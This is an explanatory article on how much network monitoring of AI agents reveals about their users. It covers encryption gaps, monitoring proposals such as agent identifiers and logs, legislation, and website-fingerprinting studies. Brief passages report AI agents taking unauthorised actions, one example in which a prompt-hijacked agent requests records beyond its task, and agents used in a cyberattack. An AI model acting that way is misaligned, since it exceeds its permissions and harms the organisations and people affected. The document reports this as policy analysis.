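# How much monitoring AI agents' network traffic reveals about the people they act for

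## What can someone watching the network see when an AI agent works for a person?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as web browsing or code. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Most of an agent's tools run on other people's computers, so the agent exchanges data with them over the internet, and whoever runs a network along the way can record part of it. Encryption hides the content of nearly all this data, but the network operator can still see which machines connected, when, and how much data passed between them. This information is called traffic metadata, and inferring activity from it without decrypting anything is called traffic analysis. Governments, companies and researchers hope to use these records to find harmful agents, but the records also cover everyone else's agents.

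Suppose that a man has just learned he has multiple sclerosis. He has told nobody at work. He asks an agent on his laptop to compare the available treatments and write him a short report. Behind the request lies a private goal, meaning something the principal wants from a task, or a personal fact behind it, that he has not disclosed to whoever is watching. Here it is that he has the disease and is choosing a drug for it. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, describe the loop that research agents of this kind run. For the man's request it would go roughly like this:

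1. The agent hands the request to a language model, which splits it into narrower queries. If the model runs on the laptop, nothing leaves the machine. If it runs at an AI company, the request goes out and the plan comes back over an encrypted connection.
2. The agent sends each query to a search service. An observer can see contact with the service but not the words of the query.
3. For each promising result, the laptop looks up the site's address, opens a connection and fetches the page. A full browser also pulls in images, scripts and trackers from other companies' servers, and these need look-ups and connections of their own.
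4. Some results are files. A trial report in PDF arrives over the same sort of connection as a web page, usually as a longer run of incoming data.
5. The agent distils notes from what it has fetched, which may mean more calls to the model, and decides whether it knows enough. If not, it goes back to searching. If so, it writes the report.

All this leaves a record of metadata, called the task's trace. The trace is long, since Jeong and colleagues report that a research agent visits 70 to 140 domains per query. In the setting they study, an observer on the network path sees the names of the sites, the order of the visits, their timing and the amounts of data. The observer does not see page text, the man's request, the agent's own queries or the part of a web address after the site's name, which often contains a search phrase.

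Those gaps protect the man with multiple sclerosis less than one might hope. If his agent contacts a neurology clinic, a patients' charity, a drug maker and a register of clinical trials within a few minutes, an observer will have little doubt about the topic. The observer will be less sure of the reason, because a patient, a patient's brother or a medical student could each produce that trace.

### What web encryption hides and what it leaves visible

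Ordinary web encryption uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that the "s" in "https" indicates. TLS protects the content of a connection once it is established, but most leaks happen while the two machines are still setting up the connection.

The first information to leak is the name of the site the agent is about to contact. Before a computer can contact a site, it asks a server called a resolver, often run by the internet provider, for the site's numerical address. These queries use the Domain Name System (DNS), and by default both the query and the answer are unencrypted. Huston (2026) observes in *Encrypted DNS at OARC 46* that almost every online transaction starts with such a query, so a complete set of one person's queries would give a fairly complete profile of what they do online.

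The two machines then agree on encryption keys in an exchange called the handshake. One server may host thousands of sites, so the visiting computer has to name the one it wants in its opening message. TLS 1.3, the current version of the encryption protocol, encrypts most of the handshake but not that name. *RFC 9849*, a standard written by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues to encrypt the name too, calls it "perhaps the most sensitive information left unencrypted".

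Numerical addresses stay visible because networks need them to deliver data. How much an address reveals depends on how the site is hosted. A clinic with its own server is easy to identify, but one that shares an address with many unrelated sites is not. The size and timing of the traffic also stay visible, since encryption does little to disguise them.

Someone monitoring traffic can sometimes learn something private about a visitor from a site's name alone, without reading any of its pages. *Sen. Wyden* (Keith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden pressed US federal agencies to hide the names of their sites from people monitoring traffic. According to Amir (2026), in *FBI tip line and veterans crisis site among 350 federal web addresses*, the 350 federal web addresses that exposed their visitors included an FBI tip line and a crisis site for veterans.

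### How far the newer protections have spread

Encrypting DNS queries hides them from anyone watching the network between the user and the resolver. Huston reports that about a quarter of the queries reaching 1.1.1.1, Cloudflare's large public resolver, are encrypted, 15% with DNS over HTTPS and 10% with DNS over TLS. People who use a public resolver have usually chosen it deliberately, and he suspects that the shares are much smaller at internet providers' own resolvers. Encryption would change little there anyway, because a provider that runs the resolver can read the queries it receives.

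Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) is a newer remedy for the handshake leak. The visiting computer sends an outer greeting that names only the hosting company, with the real greeting encrypted inside it. An observer can see that someone connected to Cloudflare, for example, but not which site behind it they visited. Rescorla and colleagues warn that ECH is not enough alone, because an unencrypted DNS query or a distinctive server address still reveals the site. The protection also depends on how many sites share the same configuration. In *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues found more than a million domains sharing a single Cloudflare configuration, and some independent sites whose outer greeting contained the name it should have hidden.

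These measurements are the broadest available, though the data date from 2024 and 2025. In February 2025, 8.2% of 13.4 million domains offered ECH, and Cloudflare hosted 99.99% of those. Between April and September 2025, about 21% of Firefox clients used ECH at least once on a typical day, but they used it for a much smaller share of connections. Firefox made roughly 180 million genuine ECH handshakes a day, compared with more than 60 billion in which it sent only a dummy version, a ratio of about 0.3%.

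Hajda and colleagues also loaded pages from 150,778 sites that advertised ECH, using a Firefox extension that logged every request. The first connection kept the site's name private in 97% of cases. But on 8.9% of the sites, at least one request to the same registered domain, often to a subdomain such as an image server, lacked full protection and exposed the name. Once every script and tracker had loaded, 99.74% of the pages had leaked at least one host name. Most of those names belonged to third parties and did not identify the site directly. The study does not answer whether an observer could work out the site from them.

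Support for ECH has widened since. The standard appeared in March 2026, and by the end of April OpenSSL, the encryption library behind most web servers, had added ECH. However, in *ECH Is Done, But Can We Make It Work?*, Ristić (2026) expects the new version to take some years to reach the machines that need it. Vercel, a hosting company, has begun switching ECH on for a limited range of domains, starting in the United States. In August, Google's *4 new ways Android is protecting your network connections* (Bonné and Huang, 2026) announced Android 17 as the first major mobile system with broad ECH support.

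An agent may not benefit from any of this. Browsers support ECH, but many agents fetch pages through ordinary networking code instead. According to Android Developers' *Adopting Encrypted Client Hello (ECH)*, an app gets the protection by default only if its networking library supports it, and a script on a laptop likewise depends on its library. Because only a minority of sites use ECH and a trace contains dozens of sites, someone observing a typical local agent in 2026 can still expect to read most of the site names.

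### Who is in a position to watch

What someone can see from an observation point, the place where they watch traffic, depends heavily on where the agent runs. A local agent browses from the user's own machine, while a cloud-run agent browses from the AI provider's data centre, and the user's machine communicates only with the provider for that work.

| Observation point | Agent on the user's machine | Agent in a provider's data centre |
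|---|---|---|
| Internet provider | Address, size and timing of every connection; site names unless encrypted look-ups and ECH both hide them | One service, the AI provider, with the size and timing of the exchange |
| Employer's firewall | The same, plus searches and page contents if the employer decrypts traffic | The same, plus the request and the answer if the employer decrypts traffic |
| Website or delivery network | Each page requested from the sites it serves, and the user's network address | Each page requested from the sites it serves, but the data centre's address |
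| AI provider | Nothing if the model is also local; otherwise whatever the agent sends to the model | The request, the searches, the pages and the answer |

The employer's row differs from the internet provider's because an employer usually controls the device as well as the network. Rescorla and colleagues note that a managed business can turn ECH off by policy, or intercept and decrypt staff connections. Ristić writes that employers usually do this by fully controlling name look-ups and using their own certificate, which company machines accept as genuine. The man with multiple sclerosis would therefore be unwise to run his comparison on a work laptop, even if the clinic's encryption is good.

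A delivery network, such as Cloudflare, is a company that serves web pages for many sites. It usually decrypts the connection itself, so it can read the requests. ECH hides the site's name from the internet provider but not from the delivery network, which has to decrypt the name to know where to send the visitor. At present, one firm nearly always runs that network.

A virtual private network (VPN) involves a similar trade-off. It sends all traffic through the VPN company's server, so the internet provider can't view the activity directly. But Nextgov's *Senator asks NSA to update Americans about VPN spying risks* (2026) cites a Congressional Research Service warning that anyone able to monitor or compromise that server may be able to match the traffic going in with the traffic coming out.

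People often choose a local agent for privacy, and it does protect them from the AI provider. But Jeong and colleagues point out that local browsing is visible to the internet provider and the employer in a way that cloud-run browsing is not. If the man used a cloud-run agent instead, his internet provider wouldn't see visits to the clinic's or charity's sites, but the AI provider would handle the entire task, including the information about his illness. How much of that the AI provider keeps depends on its policies. Many agents browse from the user's machine but call a model in a data centre, so they reveal something to both the internet provider and the AI provider.

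Even a single encrypted connection to an AI provider can reveal what kind of task an agent is doing. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, recorded encrypted traffic between users and cloud-run agents and found that different activities produced different patterns. A web search produced bursts of traffic during the retrieval and then during the summary. Writing code and running it remotely involved a long exchange with many steps, and generating an image produced some text, a pause and then a large burst. From such patterns, the man's internet provider might infer that his agent had searched the web and delivered a file. It would not learn the subject this way unless the agent were specialised. Regular use of a diagnosis agent, for example, could suggest a health concern whatever the messages contain.

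### What a success rate means

Studies of traffic analysis report how often a method gives the right answer, and those figures depend on the test. In a closed-world test, the right answer is always one the method was trained to identify, such as which of 100 known sites a user visited. In an open-world test, as on a real network, the user may have done something the method wasn't trained on, so it must also detect when none of the known answers applies. Zhang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on 50 agents, and the typical score was lower in the open-world test.

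Four quantities describe a method that raises flags. Say that it looks for people researching treatments for multiple sclerosis. Recall is the share of real cases it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of all other cases it flags wrongly. The base rate is how common real cases are in all the traffic watched. Precision is the share of flags that are right, which is what anyone acting on a flag needs to know, and it follows from the other three:

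precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The top line is the proportion of all traffic that the method flags correctly. The bottom line adds the proportion it flags by mistake.

When real cases are rare, most of a method's flags can be wrong, even with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. If one task in 1,000 is a real case, then 100,000 tasks include 100 real cases, and the method flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900 tasks, which is 999. Only 90 of its 1,089 flags are correct, a precision of about 8%.

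The figure is low almost entirely because the base rate is low. In a closed-world test with 50 equally common candidates, each has a base rate of 2%, twenty times the rate in this example, so strong closed-world results are weak evidence of high precision on a live network.

A flag raises the chance that a given task concerned multiple sclerosis treatment from one in 1,000 to about 8%, or one in twelve. That is too low to justify accusing anyone, but it still reveals something about the person and may be enough for an advertiser. For half the flags to be right, at the same recall and base rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

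## Who wants to monitor agent traffic, and what would they collect?

Researchers, security analysts, legislators and the companies that protect websites have all proposed ways to monitor AI agents. Most want agents to identify themselves, or want the companies that run agents to check what the agents do. Few ask for the raw network traffic that the man with multiple sclerosis leaves behind, but self-identification or company checks could expose his private goal more directly than traffic analysis would.

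### Identifiers, live checks and logs

Much of the debate goes back to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which argued that society needs to know who uses agents, where, how and why. An agent, it warned, can take many consequential steps before any person notices, and tests before release cannot anticipate which tools users will connect it to. Collecting the reasons people use agents affects their privacy, because someone who uses an agent for personal business often wants to keep the reason private.

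The first of the paper's three measures is the agent identifier, a credential that travels with an agent's traffic and shows which agent it is and sometimes who is behind it. Chan and colleagues leave open whether an agent would send its identifier with every request or only with significant ones, such as purchases, and whether the identifier would point to one particular agent or show only that some agent was involved. The identifier could also link to an "agent card" listing the agent's tools and permissions, its user, and even the goals the user has given it. If people reported an agent for running a financial scam, a regulator could match the identifier on its transactions to the card, then ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down.

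Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's actions as it takes them and stepping in when something looks wrong. Chan and colleagues stress that this does not require anyone to keep records, and compare it to a messaging app whose filter deletes abusive messages without saving the conversation. Such a filter catches only what it can recognise immediately, so it suits clear rules, such as a usage cap, better than subtle harms. It also has to read the agent's activity, even if it saves none of it. "No logging" can also be a loose term, since Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours at the time of the paper.

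Activity logs are the most revealing of these measures. They record an agent's inputs and outputs so that investigators can later trace a harm to its cause. Chan and colleagues expect that some logs would have to be kept for a significant period after the agent stops running, because some harms take a long time to show. They also expect that investigators would sometimes have to combine the logs of several agents, because a user may continue the same project with a new one.

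They warn that if agents take over much of what people do, data about agents might be "tantamount to information about the users". This data may even be easier to collect than data about people, because one company handles everything the agent does. That company or a government could abuse this access. The main remedies they propose for this privacy problem are to collect less about low-risk activities and to limit who sees what. A researcher might get only summary statistics, while an investigator would need to show a compelling reason to see a named user's records.

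An agent is harder to monitor when someone runs it on their own hardware with a downloaded model, because no provider oversees the task. Chan and colleagues suggest two substitutes: cloud companies could check their larger customers, and online services could turn away agents that have no identifier. Both would concentrate power. A handful of companies supply most cloud computing, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. If useful services admitted only agents from certified companies, people would have to use those companies, however much data the companies logged. Chan and colleagues also suggest limiting the identifier requirement to high-risk services, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens, and prioritizing it for business use over personal use. The man's agent would then not need an identifier to look up drug trials.

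In the group's later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) give more thought to hiding the user's name. They propose "identity binding", in which someone verifies a person's or company's legal identity, then links it to an agent or its actions. The link need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only for legal action, or the credential could show just that a real person is responsible. They compare this to a car's number plate, which lets the authorities find the owner without displaying the owner's name.

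A camera network can follow a number plate around a city without knowing whose it is, and a few regular stops will usually suggest the owner. A persistent agent identifier allows the same tracking and inference online. The paper's idea of separate channels, which keep agent traffic apart from all other traffic to a service, could also help an observer if the separation were visible on the network, because the observer would no longer have to work out which connections came from an agent.

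### A plan for catching hacking agents

By 2026 the case for identifiers rested heavily on cyberattacks. A plan by Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, begins with an operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude Code agent against about thirty organisations, and agents did 80–90% of the work. Attackers can spread the steps of such an attack over several models and companies, so that no single company sees enough to recognise it.

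Their remedy begins with identifiers for any outside agent that deals with critical infrastructure, starting with healthcare and finance. Each agent would carry a lasting, cryptographically verifiable identifier and a description of itself, and a registry would confirm that both were genuine and still valid. The plan illustrates this with an invented hospital whose agent submits insurance claims:

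1. The hospital registers the agent, which receives a signed token. The token holds the agent's identifier, the hospital's name, the underlying model, the permitted task (submitting claims) and the name of the employee who authorised it.
2. The agent presents the token to an insurer, which checks the signature against the registry and lets it in.
3. While submitting a claim, the agent starts asking for the patient's past insurance records, which its permitted task does not cover. The insurer spots the mismatch and blocks it.
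4. The insurer warns other healthcare organisations about that identifier and contacts the hospital, which finds that a malicious prompt had hijacked the agent.

This works well because the agent has one narrow job, and the insurer already knows what it is. But if the man's personal agent had to declare its task in the same way, the declaration would be something like "compare treatments for multiple sclerosis", and every service that read the token would learn something he has told nobody at work. A vaguer declaration, such as "research", would protect him but give the defender little to check the agent's behaviour against.

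Mittelsteadt and colleagues say that a basic version, with only an identifier, a little information about its origin and a note of whether it is still valid, would let a service learn an agent's normal behaviour, track a compromised agent and match an agent's activity across organisations. Matching activity across organisations is what makes the plan valuable against a dispersed attack. It is also the main risk to ordinary users, and that risk remains even if the token leaves out the name and the task.

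To do the matching, they want governments to broaden the responsibilities of existing threat-sharing bodies and help set up an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange. AI companies, cloud platforms and other firms would send the exchange signals about suspected attacks, and it would look for patterns and coordinate the response. They also recommend studying whether a system like CRISP would work for agents. In CRISP, a US programme, electricity companies place sensors at the edge of their networks and pool the traffic data for analysis. A system like this is the part of the plan closest to the network monitoring described in the previous section.

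Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that keeping detailed identity records may conflict with the EU's data protection law, and they call for public money for privacy-preserving technology. One candidate is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets an agent prove a claim, such as "I am authorised to make payments", without revealing who authorised it. Another would let a central body see that the same agent appears in several incident reports without learning which organisations filed them. The second method protects the organisations more than the user, since the agent's identifier is the very thing being matched. Neither is in wide use yet. (Credentials that services cannot link to one another would address this directly.)

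The plan describes several ways attackers could avoid being identified. An agent running on an attacker's own model will usually carry no identifier. A sophisticated attacker can keep changing identifiers, or steal one. An agent that works through an ordinary browser may look just like a person. The identifiers would therefore describe law-abiding users far more completely than determined criminals, although they would still help with hijacked agents and make it easier to set known traffic aside. The plan works only if a large share of agents carry identifiers, so most of the people it records will have done nothing wrong.

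### Bills in the US Congress

The Stop Rogue AI Act concerns agents inside an organisation's own systems. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents it as a response to OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and to other tests in which agents took unauthorised actions. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it in September 2026. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for four things, which the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer lists in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026):

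- a continuous inventory of every agent on an organisation's systems
- verifiable proof of who built and operates each one
- real-time monitoring for data theft, for agents that exceed their limits, and for prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page or file hijacks an agent
- the power to revoke an agent's access at any time

Federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. The standards would serve as guidance for other organisations.

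The bill would not affect the man at home, but it could affect him considerably if he used his work laptop. An inventory that includes unregistered agents requires someone to search for them on employees' devices or in network traffic. Infoblox, a network-security company that supports the bill, favours discovery standards built on existing infrastructure such as the domain name system. This could simply mean a directory where owners list their agents. If it also meant searching employees' domain look-ups for signs of agents, the employer would be going through everyone's browsing.

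Another bill, the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, comes from the dispute over AI companies copying news articles. More than 300 media representatives went to the Capitol in September 2026 to support it. Bailey and Vartanian (2026), in *Breaking the Open Web Won't Stop the Bad Bots*, object that it would make anyone who uses automated tools to visit a website state who they are and why they are collecting public information. They worry chiefly about reporters, who use automated collection for investigations such as the Wall Street Journal's study of 31,000 financial disclosures by US officials. On their reading, the bill would also apply to the man's agent, which would have to state his private goal as its purpose.

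### What websites want to know

Website operators have practical reasons to want to know who is visiting. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) mentions liability when an agent buys the wrong thing, security, better service for agents, and the loss of advertising when no human sees the page. These purposes require different information, and some don't require identity. For example, a site can check that an agent has permission to do something without knowing who gave it.

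The leading technical answer is a protocol called Web Bot Auth. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes how a bot signs its requests with a private key, and the website checks the signatures against the matching public key, which the bot publishes at a fixed place on a web domain. The site then knows which service sent the request without having to trust the name the bot gives itself. *The age of agents* (Lee) extends the idea to "signed agents", which take instructions from individual users while the platform that runs them signs their requests.

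Used this way, the protocol reveals fairly little about any one person. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that it shows which organisation an agent belongs to but does not distinguish between that organisation's agents. A clinic would learn that an agent from a certain AI company had visited its website, and that company may have millions of customers. Someone who signed requests from their own domain would be easier to identify, because they would not share that domain with millions of others.

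Cloudflare, whose delivery network sits in front of a large part of the web, describes agents in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) as intermediaries that hide users from websites. According to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), the company holds that a site should be able to recognise, serve and hold accountable a user who comes through an agent, just as if the user had visited directly. It has announced a coalition to take this idea to standards bodies. It also offers its customers a "Hashed User ID", a scrambled code that stands for one account behind a shared agent, so a shop can block one abusive customer without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent.

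Cloudflare fairly points out that websites used to have much of this information, since a direct visitor has a network address and usually a cookie. A site that can single out one abuser also has less reason to ban all agents. But people can clear cookies or switch browsers, whereas an identifier issued by the company that runs the agent may be harder to get rid of. If a user had the same identifier at every site, the clinic, the charity and the drug maker could compare records and find that one person had visited all of them. Giving each site a different identifier would stop them from matching records this way, though the issuer might still be able to link the visits.

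Flanagan is most concerned about this kind of linking. She contrasts knowing that someone visited several airline websites with knowing that they asked their agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company in the transaction needs all of that information, but an identifier that works across services, or a chain of permissions passed from one service to the next, could let somebody assemble it.

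Others object on behalf of the open web. In its June 2026 essay *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, the digital rights group EFF defends automated access for journalists, archives, security researchers and price-comparison tools, and warns that publishers and large technology companies both threaten it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards. According to its *Web Bot Auth* page, a working group is chartered to let bots authenticate themselves securely, and the IETF timetable had the main specifications going forward for approval in April 2026. Rescorla and Barnes (2026) were still disputing the basic approach in July, in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*. They accept that identifying each bot helps a site block those that misbehave, but argue that it also lets the site discriminate precisely against bots that act in the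 public interest. Cloudflare (2026) had itself observed in April that websites welcome some bots and want to keep out some humans, so telling bots from humans does not settle which visitors to admit.

### Four levels of recording

For assessing privacy, it is more useful to sort these proposals by what would be recorded than by who would do the monitoring.

| Level | What the record contains | Proposals that call for it |
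|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which agent it is, who runs it and sometimes who uses it | Agent identifiers and registries, Web Bot Auth, hashed user codes, both bills |
| Traffic shape | The size and timing of the data | None on its own; security teams would use it to notice unusual behaviour by an identified agent |
| Destinations | The sites and services the agent contacted | Reconstruction of an attack, pooled logs, network sensors |
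| Content | Requests, pages, actions and answers | Activity logs, live checks for prompt injection and data theft, agent cards that state a goal |

The levels are not in strict order of harm. Identity can be harmful even though it appears to be the mildest, because an identifier lets someone join records that reveal little separately. A bare identifier discloses nothing about illness or money, but if the clinic, the charity and the trials register pooled their logs under a shared one, they could rebuild the man's list of visits without any access to the network.

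A live check for prompt injection has to read the text of a web page, because nobody can reliably find a malicious instruction from the page's size. For the man's privacy, where the check runs then matters more than what it reads. A program on his own laptop could read everything without reporting any of it, while the same program at his employer or his AI provider would expose his request to someone else.

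### Legal limits on keeping the records

The EU's 2002 ePrivacy Directive makes traffic data confidential, along with the content of communications. Public network operators must erase or anonymise traffic data once they no longer need it to carry the communication, with exceptions for billing and for certain services the customer has agreed to. Member states may make further exceptions that are necessary and proportionate to protect national security or fight crime.

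The EU's Court of Justice has applied that condition strictly. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) it struck down an EU law that required providers to keep everyone's communications records for six months to two years. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) it held that national laws could not order general and indiscriminate retention to fight crime either. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) it allowed such retention for a limited time when a country faces a serious and genuine threat to its national security that is present or foreseeable.

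The 2020 judgment is the most relevant to agents because it also dealt with automated analysis. French law let the authorities require providers to scan their customers' traffic data for patterns that might indicate terrorism. The Court allowed this only in response to a similarly serious threat, for a strictly limited time, and with review by a court or an independent body. A law that made internet providers screen all traffic for misbehaving agents would probably have to pass the same test, and ordinary fraud or scraping would not be a serious enough threat.

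The Court has been more lenient about customers' own internet addresses, which show who was connected but not which sites they visited. In 2024 it accepted that states could order providers to keep these addresses for all customers to fight any kind of crime, as long as the way providers stored them ruled out precise conclusions about people's private lives. The Court might accept a register of agent identifiers for the same reason if the register stood alone, but it would be less likely to if investigators could match the register to the logs of clinics and banks.

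These rules apply mainly to governments and communications providers. A website, employer or AI company that logs agents is subject mainly to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which allows it to collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose.

The United States has no general law requiring internet providers to keep or delete traffic records. The main constitutional limit comes from *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which police had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records without a warrant. Under older cases, people lost most of their constitutional protection for information they had given to a company. The Supreme Court declined to extend that rule to phone location records because they are deeply revealing and phones generate them automatically. It held that police generally need a warrant to obtain seven days or more of these records.

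A lawyer could make a similar argument about an agent's trace, because the trace can reveal an illness and the user does not choose each connection. But the Court called its decision narrow, and several federal appeals courts have refused to extend it to internet addresses. In January 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Chatrie v. United States*, about warrants for the location data of every phone near a crime scene, which is relevant to anyone relying on *Carpenter*. Both cases concern government searches. The Constitution does not require an employer to get a warrant before it lists the agents on its network, or a delivery network to get one before it gives each user a code.

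## How much does encrypted web browsing reveal?

An observer who cannot see a site's name, or who can see the name but not the page, can still try to infer the site or page from the size, direction and timing of the data. Researchers have studied this technique, called website fingerprinting, for about two decades, nearly always on people's browsing rather than agents'. It works extremely well in the laboratory, but results on real traffic range from poor to very good, depending mostly on how many pages the observer is looking for, how rare visits to them are, and how recently the observer has studied them.

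### Why a page has a fingerprint

To load a web page, a browser fetches the text, then the images, scripts and fonts that the page uses. It fetches roughly the same files in roughly the same order on each visit, so the traffic follows a similar pattern. A page with thirty product photographs produces a very different pattern from a page of plain text.

To use these patterns, an observer loads each page of interest many times, records the traffic, and labels each recording with the page's name. A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, then compares a new recording with the labelled ones and picks the closest match. It can identify only pages that somebody recorded in advance. To detect the visits of the man with multiple sclerosis this way, an observer would have to decide beforehand to look for pages about his disease.

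### Tor and the laboratory record

Most of the research uses Tor, a network that hides which sites its users visit. Tor sends each connection through three relays, most of them run by volunteers. The operator of the first relay, called the guard, can see the user's address but not the destination, while the operator of the last, called the exit, can see only the destination. Someone watching traffic near the user defeats Tor's main protection if they can recognise a site from its traffic pattern.

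Tor is also a hard test for website fingerprinting because it packs data into cells of equal size, which hides the packet sizes that reveal so much on ordinary connections. Wang (2018), in *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting*, calls Tor the most difficult target among the anonymity networks in use and notes that methods that succeed on it tend to succeed against other privacy tools too.

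In 2009 Dominik Herrmann and colleagues published the first test on Tor. Their method identified about 3% of visits to 775 sites, compared with over 90% when the same traffic went through simpler encrypted tunnels. In 2011 Andriy Panchenko and colleagues raised the Tor figure to about 55%. They also ran the first open-world test, detecting up to 73% of visits to the sites they were looking for, with a false-positive rate of 0.05%. Closed-world results of 80–90% or more soon became common. Later methods used deep learning, in which a neural network learns the useful patterns itself. *Beyond a Single Perspective* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites an accuracy of over 98% for Deep Fingerprinting, a 2018 method.

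Nearly all these figures came from automated browsers that loaded a fixed list of pages, usually popular home pages, one at a time. Panchenko's own group concluded in 2016 that no existing method would scale to realistic conditions.

### What happened with real traffic

Guesses about which sites real Tor users visit are hard to check, because Tor hides the answer from anyone watching near the user. Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022), in *Online Website Fingerprinting*, solved this by running an exit relay, where they could see each site's domain but not who was visiting. They replaced the domains with scrambled codes and destroyed the classifier afterwards. In one week of July 2020 they recorded 3.9 million traces from 671,149 sites. The classifier had to guess the site behind each trace before it could learn from that trace.

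Accuracy exceeded 95% when the classifier monitored five popular sites. It fell below 80% with 25 sites and below 60% with 100. Even these averages make the method look better than it is, because a few sites were both very popular and easy to recognise. When Cherubin and colleagues chose sites from across the popularity range, the classifier missed more than three-quarters of the visits to 262 of the 307 sites they observed. They concluded that an observer is unlikely to succeed in monitoring more than a few sites.

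In the same study, a classifier trained only on an automated browser's visits had an average precision (precision averaged over all levels of recall) of 0.03 on real traffic. One trained on real visits reached 0.52 on the same five sites. It did much worse on other sets of five sites, scoring 0.02 in one case, so performance depends heavily on which sites the observer is looking for.

Deng and colleagues tested eleven published methods under six conditions that laboratory studies tend to leave out. The measures differ between rows, so only the gap between the best and weakest methods can be compared across them.

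| Condition | Best method | Weakest method |
|---|---|---|
| Defences that add dummy traffic or disguise its pattern | Robust Fingerprinting, 96% accuracy | AWF, 32% |
| Sites revisited up to 16 months after training | Robust Fingerprinting, 69% accuracy | AWF, 37% |
| Two to five tabs open at once | ARES, average precision 0.78 | Robust Fingerprinting, 0.03 |
| Only the first 20% of the page load visible | Holmes, F1 of 0.53 | ARES, 0.03 |
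| Open world, with equal numbers of monitored and other visits | Var-CNN, 50% precision | 24% precision |
| Sites 16 months later, after retraining on ten new examples each | Robust Fingerprinting, 70% accuracy | NetCLR, 23% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are. Robust Fingerprinting performs best in three of the six tests but worst with several tabs open. ARES performs best with several tabs open but is nearly useless early in a page load. Real browsing combines these conditions, but Deng and colleagues mostly tested them one at a time.

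The open-world result looks especially bad for fingerprinting, but the data may be part of the cause. Deng and colleagues used genuine Tor traffic that Jansen, Wails and Johnson (2024) gathered at exit relays for *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting*. Each trace is labelled with a domain rather than a page, so all the pages of a large site share one label, however different their traffic.

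### The March 2026 "reality check"

Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, thought that this labelling handicapped the observer for no good reason. An observer can simply visit the pages of interest and label them exactly. Their test worked like this:

1. They ran a guard relay in Canada, and kept it going for over a year before collecting data so that real users would connect through it.
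2. They recorded the direction and timing of those users' cells as background traffic, without storing addresses or trying to find out where anyone was going.
3. Their own computers in Canada and Australia loaded 103 chosen pages through the same guard, at least 200 times each. The pages came from sites outside the 10,000 most popular, so few real users would have visited them by chance.
4. They trained each classifier on the Australian visits and some of the background. It then had to find the Canadian visits among background traffic recorded a month later, and say which page each one was.

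With ten background traces for every planted visit, Deep Fingerprinting had a recall of 92% and a precision of 96%, nearly as good as its laboratory results. Methods that relied more on timing did far worse, because the Australian computer was much further from the guard than the Canadian one. Robust Fingerprinting detected only 3% of the visits, but its performance recovered fully when it was trained on visits from both countries.

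A guard can separate a user's connections, which an internet provider cannot do. When Shadbeh and colleagues removed this advantage, Deep Fingerprinting's F1 dropped only from 0.94 to 0.92.

Shadbeh and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why website fingerprinting worked so much better than in 2022. Cherubin and colleagues labelled their training data by domain, had as few as ten examples of some sites, and trained at the exit for use at the entry, where traffic looks slightly different. Nobody can separate these effects on the original data, because Cherubin and colleagues destroyed it to protect users. But Shadbeh and colleagues cite *Repositioning Real-World Website Fingerprinting on Tor* (Jansen, Wails and Johnson, 2024), which corrected for the change of position and still got a median F1 of only 0.35. This suggests that the weaker 2022 result was due to the labels or the shortage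 of examples.

This explanation is plausible, but the planted visits in the new test came from automated browsers in both training and testing. The test therefore does not show that a classifier trained on automated visits can recognise a person's, which such classifiers failed to do in 2022. Shadbeh and colleagues reply that Tor Browser makes its users look alike and deletes their cookies, and that many sensitive pages, such as guides for protesters, are the same for everyone. They accept that people interrupt page loads and open other tabs, which their planted visits did not include. An AI agent also loads pages automatically, so its visits may resemble the planted ones more than a person's would, provided the observer trains on similar software.

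Shadbeh and colleagues also chose the ten-to-one ratio rather than measuring it. They first discarded traces of less than about 100 kilobytes, which removed over 98% of the background left by their earlier filters. This is fair, because even the smallest target page was larger, so an observer could discard those traces too. But the ratio therefore compares the target pages only with other loads of at least about 100 kilobytes.

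The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. An observer who has recently recorded a particular page has a good chance of detecting whether someone opened it, but detecting any visit to a large site, through whichever page, is much harder.

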